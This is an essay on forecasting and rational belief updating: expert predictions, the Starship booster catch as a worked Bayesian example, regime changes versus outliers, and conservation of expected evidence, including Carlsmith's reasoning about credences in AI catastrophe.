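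Yudkowsky gives two reasons why the feeling persists. The people with the best ideas determine when a breakthrough comes, and nearly everyone else, including most experts, knows less than they do. Researchers also judge difficulty by their present tools, although they will have better ones in five years. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was far off, but the panel was silent at first, and then two members offered an answer.

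The essay takes its title from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of the eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky concludes that people fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no event to make it acceptable to prepare for AGI in the same way, because every sign of AGI will be open to argument, so anyone who waits for an unmistakable signal will prepare too late.

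Yudkowsky collected cases in which experts said "far off" and were wrong. A fair test would also need the cases in which they were right, and the breakthroughs that people called imminent but that never came. People have little reason to remember either kind. A reader made this objection in MetaFilter's discussion of the essay (2017), writing that AI had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The physicist Tom Murphy encounters the same selective memory among space enthusiasts. His *Levels of Faith* describes commenters who assure him that people who call something impossible "are always proven wrong". Yet the sceptics who doubted that astronauts would reach Mars in the 1980s were right.

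Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away. He claims that an invention decades away and one that is close feel the same from inside, and he needs only some cases of each to support this. But a forecast can stay the same until the last moment and still be a good one. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay imagines rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. If an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is fifty years, and there is a 4% chance that it will arrive within two. One in every 25 forecasts like Wright's should then fail as his did, even if every forecaster reasoned well. It would be a mistake, though, to take "fifty years" as ruling out the next two.

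Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, disputes the comparison with fire alarms. Real alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting among actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks that when people do leave, it is often because the alarm wakes them up, or because a university or employer has told everyone to leave and will make a fuss if they don't. Institutions can make such rules long before an emergency, when nobody has to look frightened.

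Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people slower to react, but thinks concern usually builds gradually. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer, others investigated, and in 1976 a report from the US National Academy of Sciences helped prompt several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. Concern about splicing genes from different organisms spread in much the same way, although other scientists opposed it. On this view, the evidence will keep changing and people can decide how much of it they need before they act, so they don't have to choose between acting today and waiting for an unmistakable warning.

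Her examples are also selected, since most are dangers that people noticed. Concern that builds gradually can still build too slowly. Whether the evidence keeps changing also depends on the technology. Before 1919 anyone could see the range of aeroplanes increasing towards the width of an ocean. In 1933 there was no comparable trend to follow for fission, because nobody knew it existed.

### Always saying no

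A forecaster who predicted each year that a given trend would have no large, robust jump would be right about 99.9% of the time, according to AI Impacts' figures. Scott Alexander calls rules like this heuristics that almost always work. His examples include a futurist who dismisses every invention in the news and beats all his rivals because they occasionally fall for a scam. Alexander says a rock with "nothing ever changes" carved on it could replace him. The futurist's predictions provide no evidence about whether a change is coming, because he would say "no" either way.

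Several such experts can make a listener overconfident. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after hearing five experts agree. But if all five are following the rule, the listener has learned nothing and should stay at 99.9%. Murphy similarly notes that he had lived 20,556 days without dying but did not expect to live forever.

In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the futurist would not win if anyone kept score properly, because a single upheaval would ruin his score. That depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and a lower score is better. If one of a thousand possible changes occurs, a futurist who gave them all a probability of zero averages 0.001, and someone who gave each the correct base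 rate of 0.1% averages 0.000999, which is practically a tie. A logarithmic score would support Mowshowitz's objection, because its penalty is infinite for anyone who gave zero probability to something that happened.

Mowshowitz still sees a use for the rock on the best forecaster's desk, as a reminder not to get carried away by strange ideas that seem right. He also notes that "nothing ever changes" often fails to settle a question. A forecaster can use it to predict that any particular country will remain a democracy, but it is much less clear how to use it to predict whether at least one country will fall into dictatorship in the next ten years.

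In one of Alexander's stories, an island's volcano has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erupting each year. When honest experts report that the lava looks odd and no eruption follows, the queen punishes them for the false alarm. Experts who always say "no eruption" are promoted, and after five hundred years they are the only ones left. The chance of at least one eruption in that time is 39%. Suppose the lava changes colour before every eruption, but also in one quiet year out of fifty. An honest report of odd lava then raises the chance of an eruption that year from 0.1% to about 5%. The queen should want to hear every such report, even though about nineteen in twenty will be false alarms.

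## How much should a single surprise change a forecast?

A surprise in technology usually bears on several questions, whereas a change in the colour of lava bears only on whether the volcano will erupt this year. The same surprise may therefore justify a large revision of one forecast and almost none of another. When SpaceX's launch tower caught a returning Starship booster at the first attempt, on 13 October 2024, a viewer could have changed their mind about whether the next catch would succeed, how fast spaceflight would advance, how rockets have to work, or how good they were at forecasting.

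The catch startled even people who followed spaceflight closely. The idea had seemed "outlandish" when SpaceX first proposed it, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX pulls off mid-air launch pad capture of descending Super Heavy booster*. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Catch me back at the pad, how about that!* (2024) wrote that manoeuvring so close to the tower "seemed doomed to fail". Fortune (2024) reported that the flight director had to decide during the flight whether to try the catch, and that if the booster or the tower had been in poor condition, the booster would have come down in the Gulf, as earlier ones had. Anyone forecasting a catch therefore had to allow for the attempt being called off as well as for a crash.

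### What the catch could revise

The narrowest forecast is about the next catch. Suppose two observers both gave the first catch a 14% chance. One doubted the method. She thought there was a 20% chance that a tower could catch a booster at all, but that if it could, it would succeed 70% of the time. The other doubted the programme's pace. He thought there was a 10% chance that SpaceX was moving fast enough to succeed in half its attempts, and a 90% chance that it was moving slowly and would succeed in a tenth of them.

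Two forecasters who gave the first catch the same low chance may need to revise by different amounts, because the right revision depends on why each forecast was low. The catch proves to one of them that the method works, so she should now give the next attempt a 70% chance. The other should move only to 24%. Later attempts fit her view better. SpaceX diverted the next booster to the sea because the launch had damaged the tower, but the tower caught the two after that, in January and March 2025. Much of the doubt about a first attempt is usually about whether the method can work at all, and one success removes that part.

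A surprise may also show that a person's model left something out. Someone who thought a booster had to land on legs, as the Falcon 9's does, had not considered that a tower could catch it. An event that was very improbable under every familiar explanation suggests such a gap. Suppose a forecaster has 99% credence in explanations under which an event had a one in a thousand chance, and 1% in explanations they haven't thought of. If they guess that the event had a one in ten chance under an unknown explanation, seeing it raises that 1% to about 50%. The catch did not justify so large a revision, because even the man who thought SpaceX was moving slowly had given it a one in ten chance.

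### From a booster to Mars

The pace of progress matters most for long-range forecasts. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that spaceflight has entered a fast regime, in which it advances much more quickly than it did for most of the past fifty years, and a 90% chance that it is still in a slow one. As before, the catch has a 50% chance if the regime is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 5, so after the catch Bayes' rule turns odds of 1 to 9 into 5 to 9, and the observer's credence in the fast regime rises from 10% to about 36%.

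Now suppose that the chance of a crewed landing on Mars by 2040 is 40% in the fast regime and 5% in the slow one. The forecast is the average of those two figures, weighted by the credence in each regime:

before the catch: 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.085

after the catch: 0.357 × 0.40 + 0.643 × 0.05 ≈ 0.175

The forecast probability of a Mars landing by 2040 doubles, from 8.5% to about 17.5%, but a landing remains improbable. The booster catch was five times as probable in a fast regime as in a slow one. Because a fast regime doesn't guarantee a landing, the catch was only 2.3 times as probable in futures where people reach Mars by 2040 as in futures where they don't.

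Other inputs give quite different answers.

| Credence in a fast regime before the catch | Chance of the catch if fast, if slow | Credence in a fast regime afterwards | Forecast of Mars by 2040, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50%, 10% | 36% | 8.5%, 17.5% |
| 2% | 50%, 10% | 9% | 5.7%, 8.2% |
| 30% | 50%, 10% | 68% | 15.5%, 29% |
| 10% | 50%, 25% | 18% | 8.5%, 11% |
| 10% | 80%, 5% | 64% | 8.5%, 27% |

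People who had followed the programme closely should have revised their forecasts less than in the first row. In a rehearsal in June 2024, the previous booster steered to a "virtual tower" over the Gulf and came down gently. Someone who knew this might have given the catch a 70% chance in a fast regime and 40% in a slow one. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.75, and the forecast for Mars rises from 8.5% to about 11%. Such a person may already have raised their forecast in June.

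A week after the catch, the astrophysicist Peter Hague wrote in Quillette's *Catching the Starship* (2024) that it was "now more likely than not that humans will reach Mars". He also thought a crewed flight likely by the 2033 launch window. On the inputs above, no catch could justify such confidence, because the forecast for 2040 can't exceed 40% even if we were certain the regime is fast.

Hague would reject that 40%. He argues that radiation and life support are mostly problems of mass, which cheap launches will solve by letting a ship carry enough shielding and supplies. Someone who accepts this might put the chance of a landing by 2040 at 80% in a fast regime, and their forecast would then rise from 12.5% to 32%. If they had also started with a credence of 30% in the fast regime, it would rise from 27.5% to 56%. So a person can coherently conclude from one catch that a Mars landing by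 2040 is more likely than not, provided they were already fairly hopeful and believed that mass was the main obstacle. A critic of that conclusion should question those two beliefs, because both sides could accept the same likelihood ratio for the catch.

Hague adds that even SpaceX's leader, Elon Musk, had expected to need three attempts. If Musk thought each attempt was about equally likely to succeed, he gave the first a chance of somewhere between a fifth and a third. He was therefore less surprised than many viewers and had less reason to revise his forecast.

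Hague's nearer forecasts were that SpaceX would show in 2025 that one Starship could refuel another in orbit, and would send uncrewed ships to Mars in the launch window at the end of 2026. SpaceX has still not refuelled a Starship in orbit, and it set aside its Mars plans before the window opened.

Users of Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, were more cautious than Hague but more hopeful than the illustrative observer. About a year after the catch, the page for the question *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (Kostas, 2022) showed the site's median date for the first crewed landing as January 2044, with a 25% chance of one before November 2036. That implies a chance of between 25% and 50% by 2040. On another question (Greg, 2016), users gave SpaceX a 0.1% chance of landing people on Mars before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because even a fast programme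 could hardly be ready by 2030. If the chance of a landing by then is 1% in a fast regime and zero in a slow one, the catch raises the forecast from 0.1% to 0.36%.

### A second from failure

Twelve days after the catch, Musk posted a recording of himself playing a video game, with a SpaceX meeting audible in the background. SpaceNews reported that engineers in the meeting told him the booster had come within one second of aborting the catch and aiming to crash into the ground beside the tower. A wrongly set limit on engine pressure would have made a healthy rocket abort. As the landing burn started, a cover also tore off the booster just above valves that had no backup. Before the flight, the team had discussed a delay to check about a hundred abort conditions.

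Had the abort gone ahead, most observers would have seen a failed catch and lowered their forecasts. On the first set of inputs, a failure has a 50% chance in the fast regime and a 90% chance in the slow one, so it lowers the credence in the fast regime from 10% to about 6% and the forecast for Mars from 8.5% to 7%. One wrong setting and one second therefore made the difference between a forecast of 17.5% and one of 7%, although the rocket would have been equally good in both cases. Its engineers would have revised less, because they could have seen from the data that nothing was wrong with it.

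A forecaster who learns about the near miss should replace the observation "the tower caught the booster" with "the tower caught the booster, narrowly". Suppose a fifth of first catches would be this narrow in a fast programme, which has had time to check its settings, and half would be in a slow one. A narrow catch then has a 10% chance in the fast regime and a 5% chance in the slow one. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 2, which lowers the credence in the fast regime to 18% and the forecast for Mars to about 11%.

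Those fractions are open to argument, since a fast programme might also skip checks. On a forum for players of the game Kerbal Space Program, Exoscientist (2024) took the report as a reason for SpaceX to go back to landing legs and stop risking the tower. Other members replied that a second is a long time for a computer, and one cited Musk's remark that the booster's control loop runs fifty times a second. They had a point, because a margin in seconds is not a probability of failure. The torn cover is better evidence of fragility, because only luck kept it from damaging the valves. The public also heard about this by accident. Companies rarely publish how narrowly a test succeeded, so outsiders should assume that some tests that looked like clean successes nearly failed.

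In November 2024 the manager of SpaceX's Texas launch site said the company hoped to catch an upper stage within about six months and to launch as many as 25 times in 2025. SpaceX launched five times that year, lost the upper stage on the first three flights, and took two years to catch one. If a year like 2025 was three times as probable in the slow regime, the credence in a fast regime falls from the original 36% to 16%, and the forecast for Mars falls to about 10%, close to where it began. If the successes of autumn 2026, when Starship reached orbit and the tower caught a returning upper stage, were twice as probable in the fast regime, the credence then recovers to 27% and the forecast to about 14%. That forecast is still slightly too high, because fewer launch windows now remain before 2040, so the 40% and the 5% should both have come down.

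By then the tower had caught three boosters, so nobody could reasonably doubt that a catch was possible. That settled the narrow forecast, but on the broad one a person could still reasonably think spaceflight was moving only a little faster than they had thought in 2024.

### An outlier or a new regime

The catch of the ship in November 2026 prompted an even bolder claim. Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, quotes a software engineer who told readers they would get the chance to go to space in their lifetimes and added, "New era." Musk agreed. On the same flight, an alarm in the booster's fuel system had forced it to abort its own catch and come down offshore.

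Someone who calls an event the start of a new era is claiming a regime change, which is a lasting change in the process that produces such events. But the event may be an outlier, which is unusual but leaves the process as it was. If the regime has changed, a forecaster should give old observations much less weight, because they describe a process that no longer exists. The forecaster should keep the old observations and largely ignore the new one if it is an outlier.

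Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, work out how to weigh one response against the other. In their example, a friend walks from her office to meet you at a café every day. Her arrival time varies a little around a steady average until the city opens a new bridge that shortens her route. Nobody tells you about the bridge, so you have to infer it from when she arrives.

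They assume that on each day there is some probability, *p*, that the process has changed. They then define the Bayes factor surprise, *S*, as a ratio. On top is the probability of today's observation for someone starting afresh, with only the beliefs they held before they had any observations. Underneath is its probability for someone who relies on everything observed so far. The correct new belief is a mixture of two beliefs:

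new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief updated with today's observation + *w* × fresh belief based on today's observation alone

where *w* = *mS* / (1 + *mS*) and *m* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

The formula is Bayes' rule in a different form. The number *m* is the odds of a change before the observation, *S* is the likelihood ratio, and *w* is the resulting credence that a change has happened. With *p* at 0.05, *w*, the weight given to starting afresh, is about 0.34 when *S* is 10 and about 0.84 when *S* is 100. In the booster example, *p* is 0.10 and the ratio is 5, so *w* is the 36% credence in a fast regime.

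Suppose the friend usually arrives at half past five, with a standard deviation of five minutes, and a stranger who knew nothing of her habits would expect her at any time between five and six. One day she arrives at a quarter past five. The stranger would have considered that about 19 times as probable as you did, so *S* is about 19. If her route changes on average once every twenty days, you should be about 50% sure that it has changed. If it changes once in a thousand days, you should be only 2% sure, although the surprise is the same size. But if she arrives at a quarter past five again the next day, 2% becomes about 55%, and a third such day makes it 99%. When changes are rare, a single surprise should barely move the forecast, but two or three matching ones should overturn it.

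By contrast, an ordinary day, with an arrival at half past five, is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The stranger would have found that arrival much less probable than you did, so *S* is about 0.2 and the chance of a change that day falls from 5% to about 1%.

The friend might also have left early for the dentist. Liakoni and colleagues' rule treats an odd arrival as either ordinary variation or a change, but one-off exceptions are easy to add. Suppose that on 5% of days an unrelated errand brings her at a random time in the hour. Under the old pattern, each minute then has at least a twentieth of the probability that the stranger gives it, so *S* can never exceed 20. If her route also has a 5% chance of changing each day, a single observation, however extreme, can't raise the probability of a change above about 51%.

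For a very strange event, then, the size of the surprise matters less than how often lasting changes occur compared with flukes. This is hard to estimate for technologies. In AI Impacts' rough count, many jumps came with a change in the rate of progress and many did not. But it is still the right question to debate when someone announces a new era, and it is why we usually learn more from another flight than from another analysis of the last one.

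The rule also assumes that a change makes all the old observations irrelevant, but when the pace of a technology changes, much of the old evidence still applies. If reusable rockets have started a period of faster progress, launch prices from before 2010 are now much less useful for forecasting, but Earth's gravity has not changed and launch windows to Mars still open only every 26 months.

New regimes can also end. In the 1950s Wernher von Braun expected people to reach Mars around the middle of the 21st century. By 1969, after rapid advances in rocketry, he was proposing a landing in 1982. Day judges in *Forever Mars* that von Braun's first date still seems reasonable. Von Braun was right that the pace had changed, since Apollo was faster than anything before it, but the fast period ended when the government stopped paying for it. A forecaster who detects a new regime must also estimate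 how long it will last, and the surprise that reveals the regime provides little evidence about its duration.

### How people respond to each kind

The exact calculation gets longer with every observation, because the last change could have happened on any past day and each possible day requires a separate belief. Liakoni and colleagues found shortcuts that did about as well in simulations. People seem to do something similar, at least in simple games.

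Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, had 39 people play a video game in which a hidden cannon at the centre of a circle fired balls outwards. Before each shot, players placed a shield on the circle where they expected the ball. In one version, the cannon's aim stayed the same until a regime change, when it swung to a random new direction. This happened on about 14% of shots. In the other version, the aim drifted slowly, and about 14% of the balls were outliers that landed at a random spot unrelated to the aim. Players completed 240 rounds of each version.

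The researchers calculated each player's learning rate by dividing how far the player moved the shield by how far they had missed. A player who missed by 40 degrees and then moved the shield 20 degrees had a learning rate of one half. Players had higher learning rates after surprising shots than after ordinary ones when the cannon could swing to a new aim, and lower ones when stray balls were possible. With the two versions combined, surprise had no consistent effect on learning. Players varied considerably in how well they adjusted their learning rates, but on average they raised and lowered them in the directions that are correct under probability theory.

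About a third of a second after an unexpected shot, electrodes on the players' scalps recorded a similar rise in a signal called the P300, whether the shot was a stray or the first from a new aim. A larger P300 went with more learning in one version of the game and less in the other. So the brain seems to register first that something unexpected has happened, and to decide later what to do about it.

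*Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* (Li, Marble and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea again with 63 people who predicted colours. The researchers published their hypotheses before running the study. Surprising colours widened people's pupils both when the change was likely to last and when it was a one-off. Wider pupils again went with more learning in the first case and less in the second. After one-off colours, the pupils widened further around the time of the next prediction, which the researchers interpret as a second mental switch, back to the old pattern. If they are right, ignoring an outlier takes an extra step, because a person must first treat the event as different and then deliberately return to what they believed before.

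Both experiments made the problem much easier than it is for someone watching rockets. The researchers told the players which kind of surprise to expect and let them practise, and the next shot came within seconds. A person who saw the booster catch had no such instructions and had to wait weeks or months for another flight. The results suggest that people can respond sensibly to a surprise when they know its likely cause, but that how strongly they feel it is a poor guide to how much they should revise a forecast. One MetaFilter commenter wrote that the booster catch was far more impressive intellectually than SpaceX's earlier landing of two boosters side by side, but that the earlier landing had affected them more.

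### How many surprises to expect

One surprise may also make a person doubt their judgement, but they should first count their other forecasts. Someone who makes 100 independent forecasts that each give an event a 5% chance should expect about five of those events to happen. Ten or more would happen only 3% of the time. None would happen less than 1% of the time, so a forecaster who is never surprised in 100 such forecasts has probably set the probabilities too high.

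Suppose a forecaster wonders whether events they give a 5% chance really happen 10% of the time. A single surprise is twice as probable if they do, so it doubles the odds that the forecaster is overconfident. Each time such an event doesn't happen, the odds fall slightly, because that outcome is a little more probable if 5% is right. About thirteen of these outcomes cancel one surprise. Over 100 forecasts, five surprises are about five times as probable if the true figure is 5% as if it is 10%, while ten surprises are about eight times as probable if it is 10%. The forecaster can therefore settle the question fairly well from the whole record, but hardly from one surprise.

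Testing forecasts of rarer events takes a much longer record. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that a contest with *n* questions can't usefully test probabilities much below 5/*n*, since fewer than five of those events would be expected to happen. By that rule, testing forecasts of 5% takes 100 questions, and testing forecasts of 1% takes 500. Few people make 500 forecasts about technology and check them all, so someone who habitually gives new inventions a 1% chance may go a whole career without learning whether the right figure was 1% or 3%.

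The count also depends on the forecasts being independent, and forecasts about one technology rarely are. If ten of the hundred concern Starship, a single improvement to its engines could make several of them fail together. If those ten were independent and each had a 5% chance of a surprise, five or more surprises would occur about once in 16,000 tries. A forecaster who sees five has good reason to suspect a shared cause, and to check their beliefs about Starship before deciding that they are bad at forecasting in general.

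## Is it a mistake to change one's mind in a direction one could have predicted?

Forecasters who revise in a predictable direction are sometimes making a mistake, but not always. Someone who rereads their old forecasts about a technology may find that every revision went the same way. The chance they gave electric cars, for example, may have gone from 30% to 35%, then 45%, then 60%. One criticism is that they were too slow, and that anyone who could see where the forecast was heading should have gone there at once. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky describes watching other people revise "in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had jumped ahead of years earlier. He wrote that a sane person's beliefs would follow "a random epistemic walk".

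### The expected-evidence rule

In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky had himself popularised the theorem that distinguishes them. The theorem is that a coherent person's current credence equals the average of the credences they might hold later, each weighted by its probability.

Before SpaceX's first booster catch, the observer obeyed this rule in giving people an 8.5% chance of reaching Mars by 2040. The catch had a 14% chance of succeeding. Success would raise the forecast to about 17.5%, and failure would lower it to about 7%. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.14 × 17.5% + 0.86 × 7%, or about 8.5%, the same as the original forecast.

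The proof takes only a few lines. Let H be the claim that people reach Mars by 2040 and E the catch. H can come true along with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The chance that both H and E happen is the chance of E multiplied by the chance of H given E, and the same goes for "not E". Therefore

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule will change their credence in H to P(H given E) if the catch succeeds and to P(H given not E) if it fails. By the law of total probability, their current credence, P(H), is the average of these two, weighted by the probabilities of success and failure. The same proof works for any number of possible observations, and applying it day after day extends the result to any period.

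Two opposite observations therefore can't both support the same claim. Yudkowsky takes his example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and attacked the trials in a book of 1631. The court took an accused woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, but it also took calm as proof, because witches were believed to put on a bold front. A judge who would become more confident of her guilt in either case should have been more confident before looking at her. Rocket enthusiasts make the same mistake if they treat a successful flight as proof of rapid progress and an explosion as proof that the company is learning rapidly.

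*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), an economics paper, shows more generally that the rule restricts only the average of later credences. Any set of later credences, with a probability for each, could result from some possible source of evidence, provided their weighted average equals the present credence. The changes can be lopsided, with many small ones in one direction and a few large ones in the other.

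### Predictable directions

The observer of the booster catch could therefore have given six-to-one odds that the Mars forecast was about to fall. Lowering the forecast in advance would still have been a mistake, because a rise, though less likely, would have been about six times as large as the fall.

People often misremember the rule as "you can't predict which way you'll update". The AI researcher Abram Demski lists this error first in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), and gives the example of someone who mostly believes a universal law. Each day without a counterexample should make them slightly more confident. They can be nearly sure that their credence will rise tomorrow, because they are nearly sure that no counterexample will turn up. If one did, their credence would fall to zero.

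Forecasts with a deadline follow the same pattern. Suppose an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it arrives within ten years is about 18%. If a year passes without it, nine years remain and the chance falls to about 17%. After five years without it, the chance is below 10%. A good forecaster's estimate will usually decline steadily. The forecaster could not have justified giving the later, lower estimate at the start, because there was always a small chance that the invention would arrive and the estimate would jump to 100%.

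Lewis argues that predictable directions are common even without a deadline. In January 2022 users of Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Anyone who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron more often than not, since news tends to point towards what is going to happen. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. These figures satisfy the rule if good news is twice as likely as bad. A forecaster who moved to 63% straight away would face the same argument again there, and would end up at 100% without reading any news.

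Having moved years before other people is also weak evidence of being the better Bayesian, because it is hard to tell from a few results whether someone who moved early had more insight or just more confidence. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus forecast is 90%, which is well calibrated because nine of the ten events happen. A rival says 99% each time. On those nine questions the consensus gradually rises towards the rival's number, so the rival seems to have been ahead of everybody. But the miss on the tenth question raises the rival's average Brier score to 0.098, which is worse than the 0.090 of the consensus.

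Forecasters can be too slow to change their minds, but only a record of many questions can show it. If the events that someone first put at 60% happen 80% of the time, their early forecasts were too low, and their later upward revisions corrected that mistake.

### How far a credence may be expected to rise

The rule does limit how likely large increases in credence are. If a credence is now *p*, the chance that it will ever reach *x* times *p* is at most 1/*x*. A credence of 1% has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

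To see why, imagine recording the credence when it first reaches *xp*, or at the end if it never does. The average of the recorded values is still *p*, because stopping early can't raise or lower the average. Let *q* be the chance that the credence reaches *xp*. The cases where it does contribute at least *q* × *xp* to the average, and the other cases contribute at least zero, since no credence is negative. So *q* × *xp* can't exceed *p*, which means *q* can't exceed 1/*x*.

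A person can reach this limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor must report the results honestly but may choose what kind of investigation to run. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, so the judge reaches exactly 50% and convicts. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the credence by 5/3, and under the bound this can happen at most three times in five. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while believing that 70% are innocent, despite knowing what the prosecutor is doing and making no error.

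The bound matters most for very small credences. Carlsmith applies it to a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. If seeing an impressive new system would be enough to raise their credence to 1%, they should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that such a system will appear. If they think such a system is more likely than not to appear, their credence after seeing it should still be below 0.00004%.

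Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and also doubts that estimating this risk is methodologically sound. The bound does not constrain someone who declines to give a number, but it applies equally to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Anyone who is 99.99% sure should allow at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99%, because their doubt would have to rise a hundredfold.

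A related check, easier to use in conversation, is that your credence in a claim now must be at least the chance of seeing some piece of evidence multiplied by the credence you would have after seeing it. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who gives a risk less than one chance in a thousand until a leading journal publishes the case for it. If there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise the sceptic's credence above 1%, then the sceptic should already be above one in a thousand.

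The petrol-station owner could use the same check. Suppose that, besides giving electric cars an 80% chance, she gives her station a 15% chance of closing within ten years. If asked how likely it would be to close in a town where every new car was electric, she might say 60%. Her estimates then imply a risk of at least 0.8 × 60%, or 48%.

### What Carlsmith found in his own numbers

Carlsmith noticed that he had made this kind of mistake. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would by then have built AI advanced enough to cause one at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk of about 8% once such AI exists. He was therefore predicting that, on average, he would look at machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion and feel about 92% confident that they would not cause such a catastrophe.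 When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

He explains how this can happen with an invented case. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6 in his 2023 essay, will be "scary smart". If it is, he would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. His credence today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But the model is years away, and when he tries to imagine it he feels very little. He guesses that a scary smart model would bring his estimate of the risk only to 20%. The same calculation then gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 18%. Both calculations use the same forecast of what engineers will build, and they differ only because he has misjudged what he would think when he saw the model.

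The 1/*x* bound exposes the problem. Someone at 18% should allow at most a 36% chance of ever reaching 50%, since 18 is 36% of 50. Yet there is an 80% chance that the model will arrive and take him there. In principle another person could also make money from him. At a distance, he would agree to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe, on the condition that the sale goes ahead only if the model is scary smart, because he expects the ticket to be worth $20 in that case. By the time the sale takes place he would value it at $50. (Nobody could collect on this particular ticket, as Carlsmith acknowledges.)

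An inconsistency like this shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. Carlsmith could have kept his 5% and decided that his later fear would be an overreaction. The rule assumes that the later credence will be a reasonable response to evidence. People afraid of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self on AI, partly because he will have seen more by then, so he raised his estimate.

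Your estimate of a risk can also be likely to rise even when the danger will probably never materialise. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is now 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will reach the one-mile point, see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. You should not raise it now, though, because there is also a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero.

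In Grace's other, more ordinary example, you plan a long drive for three o'clock, with a one-in-ten chance that it will be cancelled. Your risk of a car accident today rises slightly as three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels, then falls with every mile you complete safely.

This is an exception to the pattern in Lewis's Macron example. A person who thinks a disaster unlikely should usually expect to grow less worried as evidence arrives, so steadily growing worry suggests that the first estimate was too low. But worry can grow without such a mistake if signs that the danger is approaching arrive before signs of how serious it is. People who expect advanced AI soon, and think it probably safe, may be in this position. On the river, though, the missing sign justifies a rise only from 8% to 10%. It doesn't justify a jump to 50%, because the bound gives such a jump at most a 16% chance,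 and the sign had an 80% chance of being absent.

### Movement and uncertainty

Carlsmith could check his numbers because he knew how he expected to react. An outsider usually has only a list of someone's past credences. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a way to test such a list without knowing what evidence the person saw or what it meant.

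"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, so a change from 10% to 40% counts as 0.3², or 0.09. Uncertainty is the credence multiplied by one minus the credence. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who obeys the expected-evidence rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people who change their minds a lot should, on average, be becoming more certain.

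The proof rests on a piece of algebra. For a single step from one credence to the next,

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2 × now − 1) × (now − next)

Under the expected-evidence rule, the average of "next" equals "now", so the right-hand side averages zero. Summing over the steps gives the same result for any number of steps.

It follows that when a question eventually gets a definite answer, the starting credence fixes the average total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes. For someone who starts at 10%, that average is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If all the news comes at once, the credence has a 10% chance of rising to 100%, a squared change of 0.81, and a 90% chance of falling to zero, a squared change of 0.01. The probability-weighted average is 0.09, and it is the same if the news arrives gradually over several years.

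Thomas Kwa uses this kind of reasoning in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. Someone who starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25. A change of one percentage point accounts for only 0.0001 of that, so if every change is that small, the person will make about 2,500 changes before becoming certain. Over ten years, that is nearly five a week. A colleague replied that the number depends heavily on how the evidence arrives. With changes of ten points, the expected number is only 25. If a 50% risk is spread evenly over ten years with no warning signs, a typical week changes the credence by about a tenth of a point. The two agreed that both patterns are consistent with the mathematics, and that nobody should aim for a particular number of revisions.

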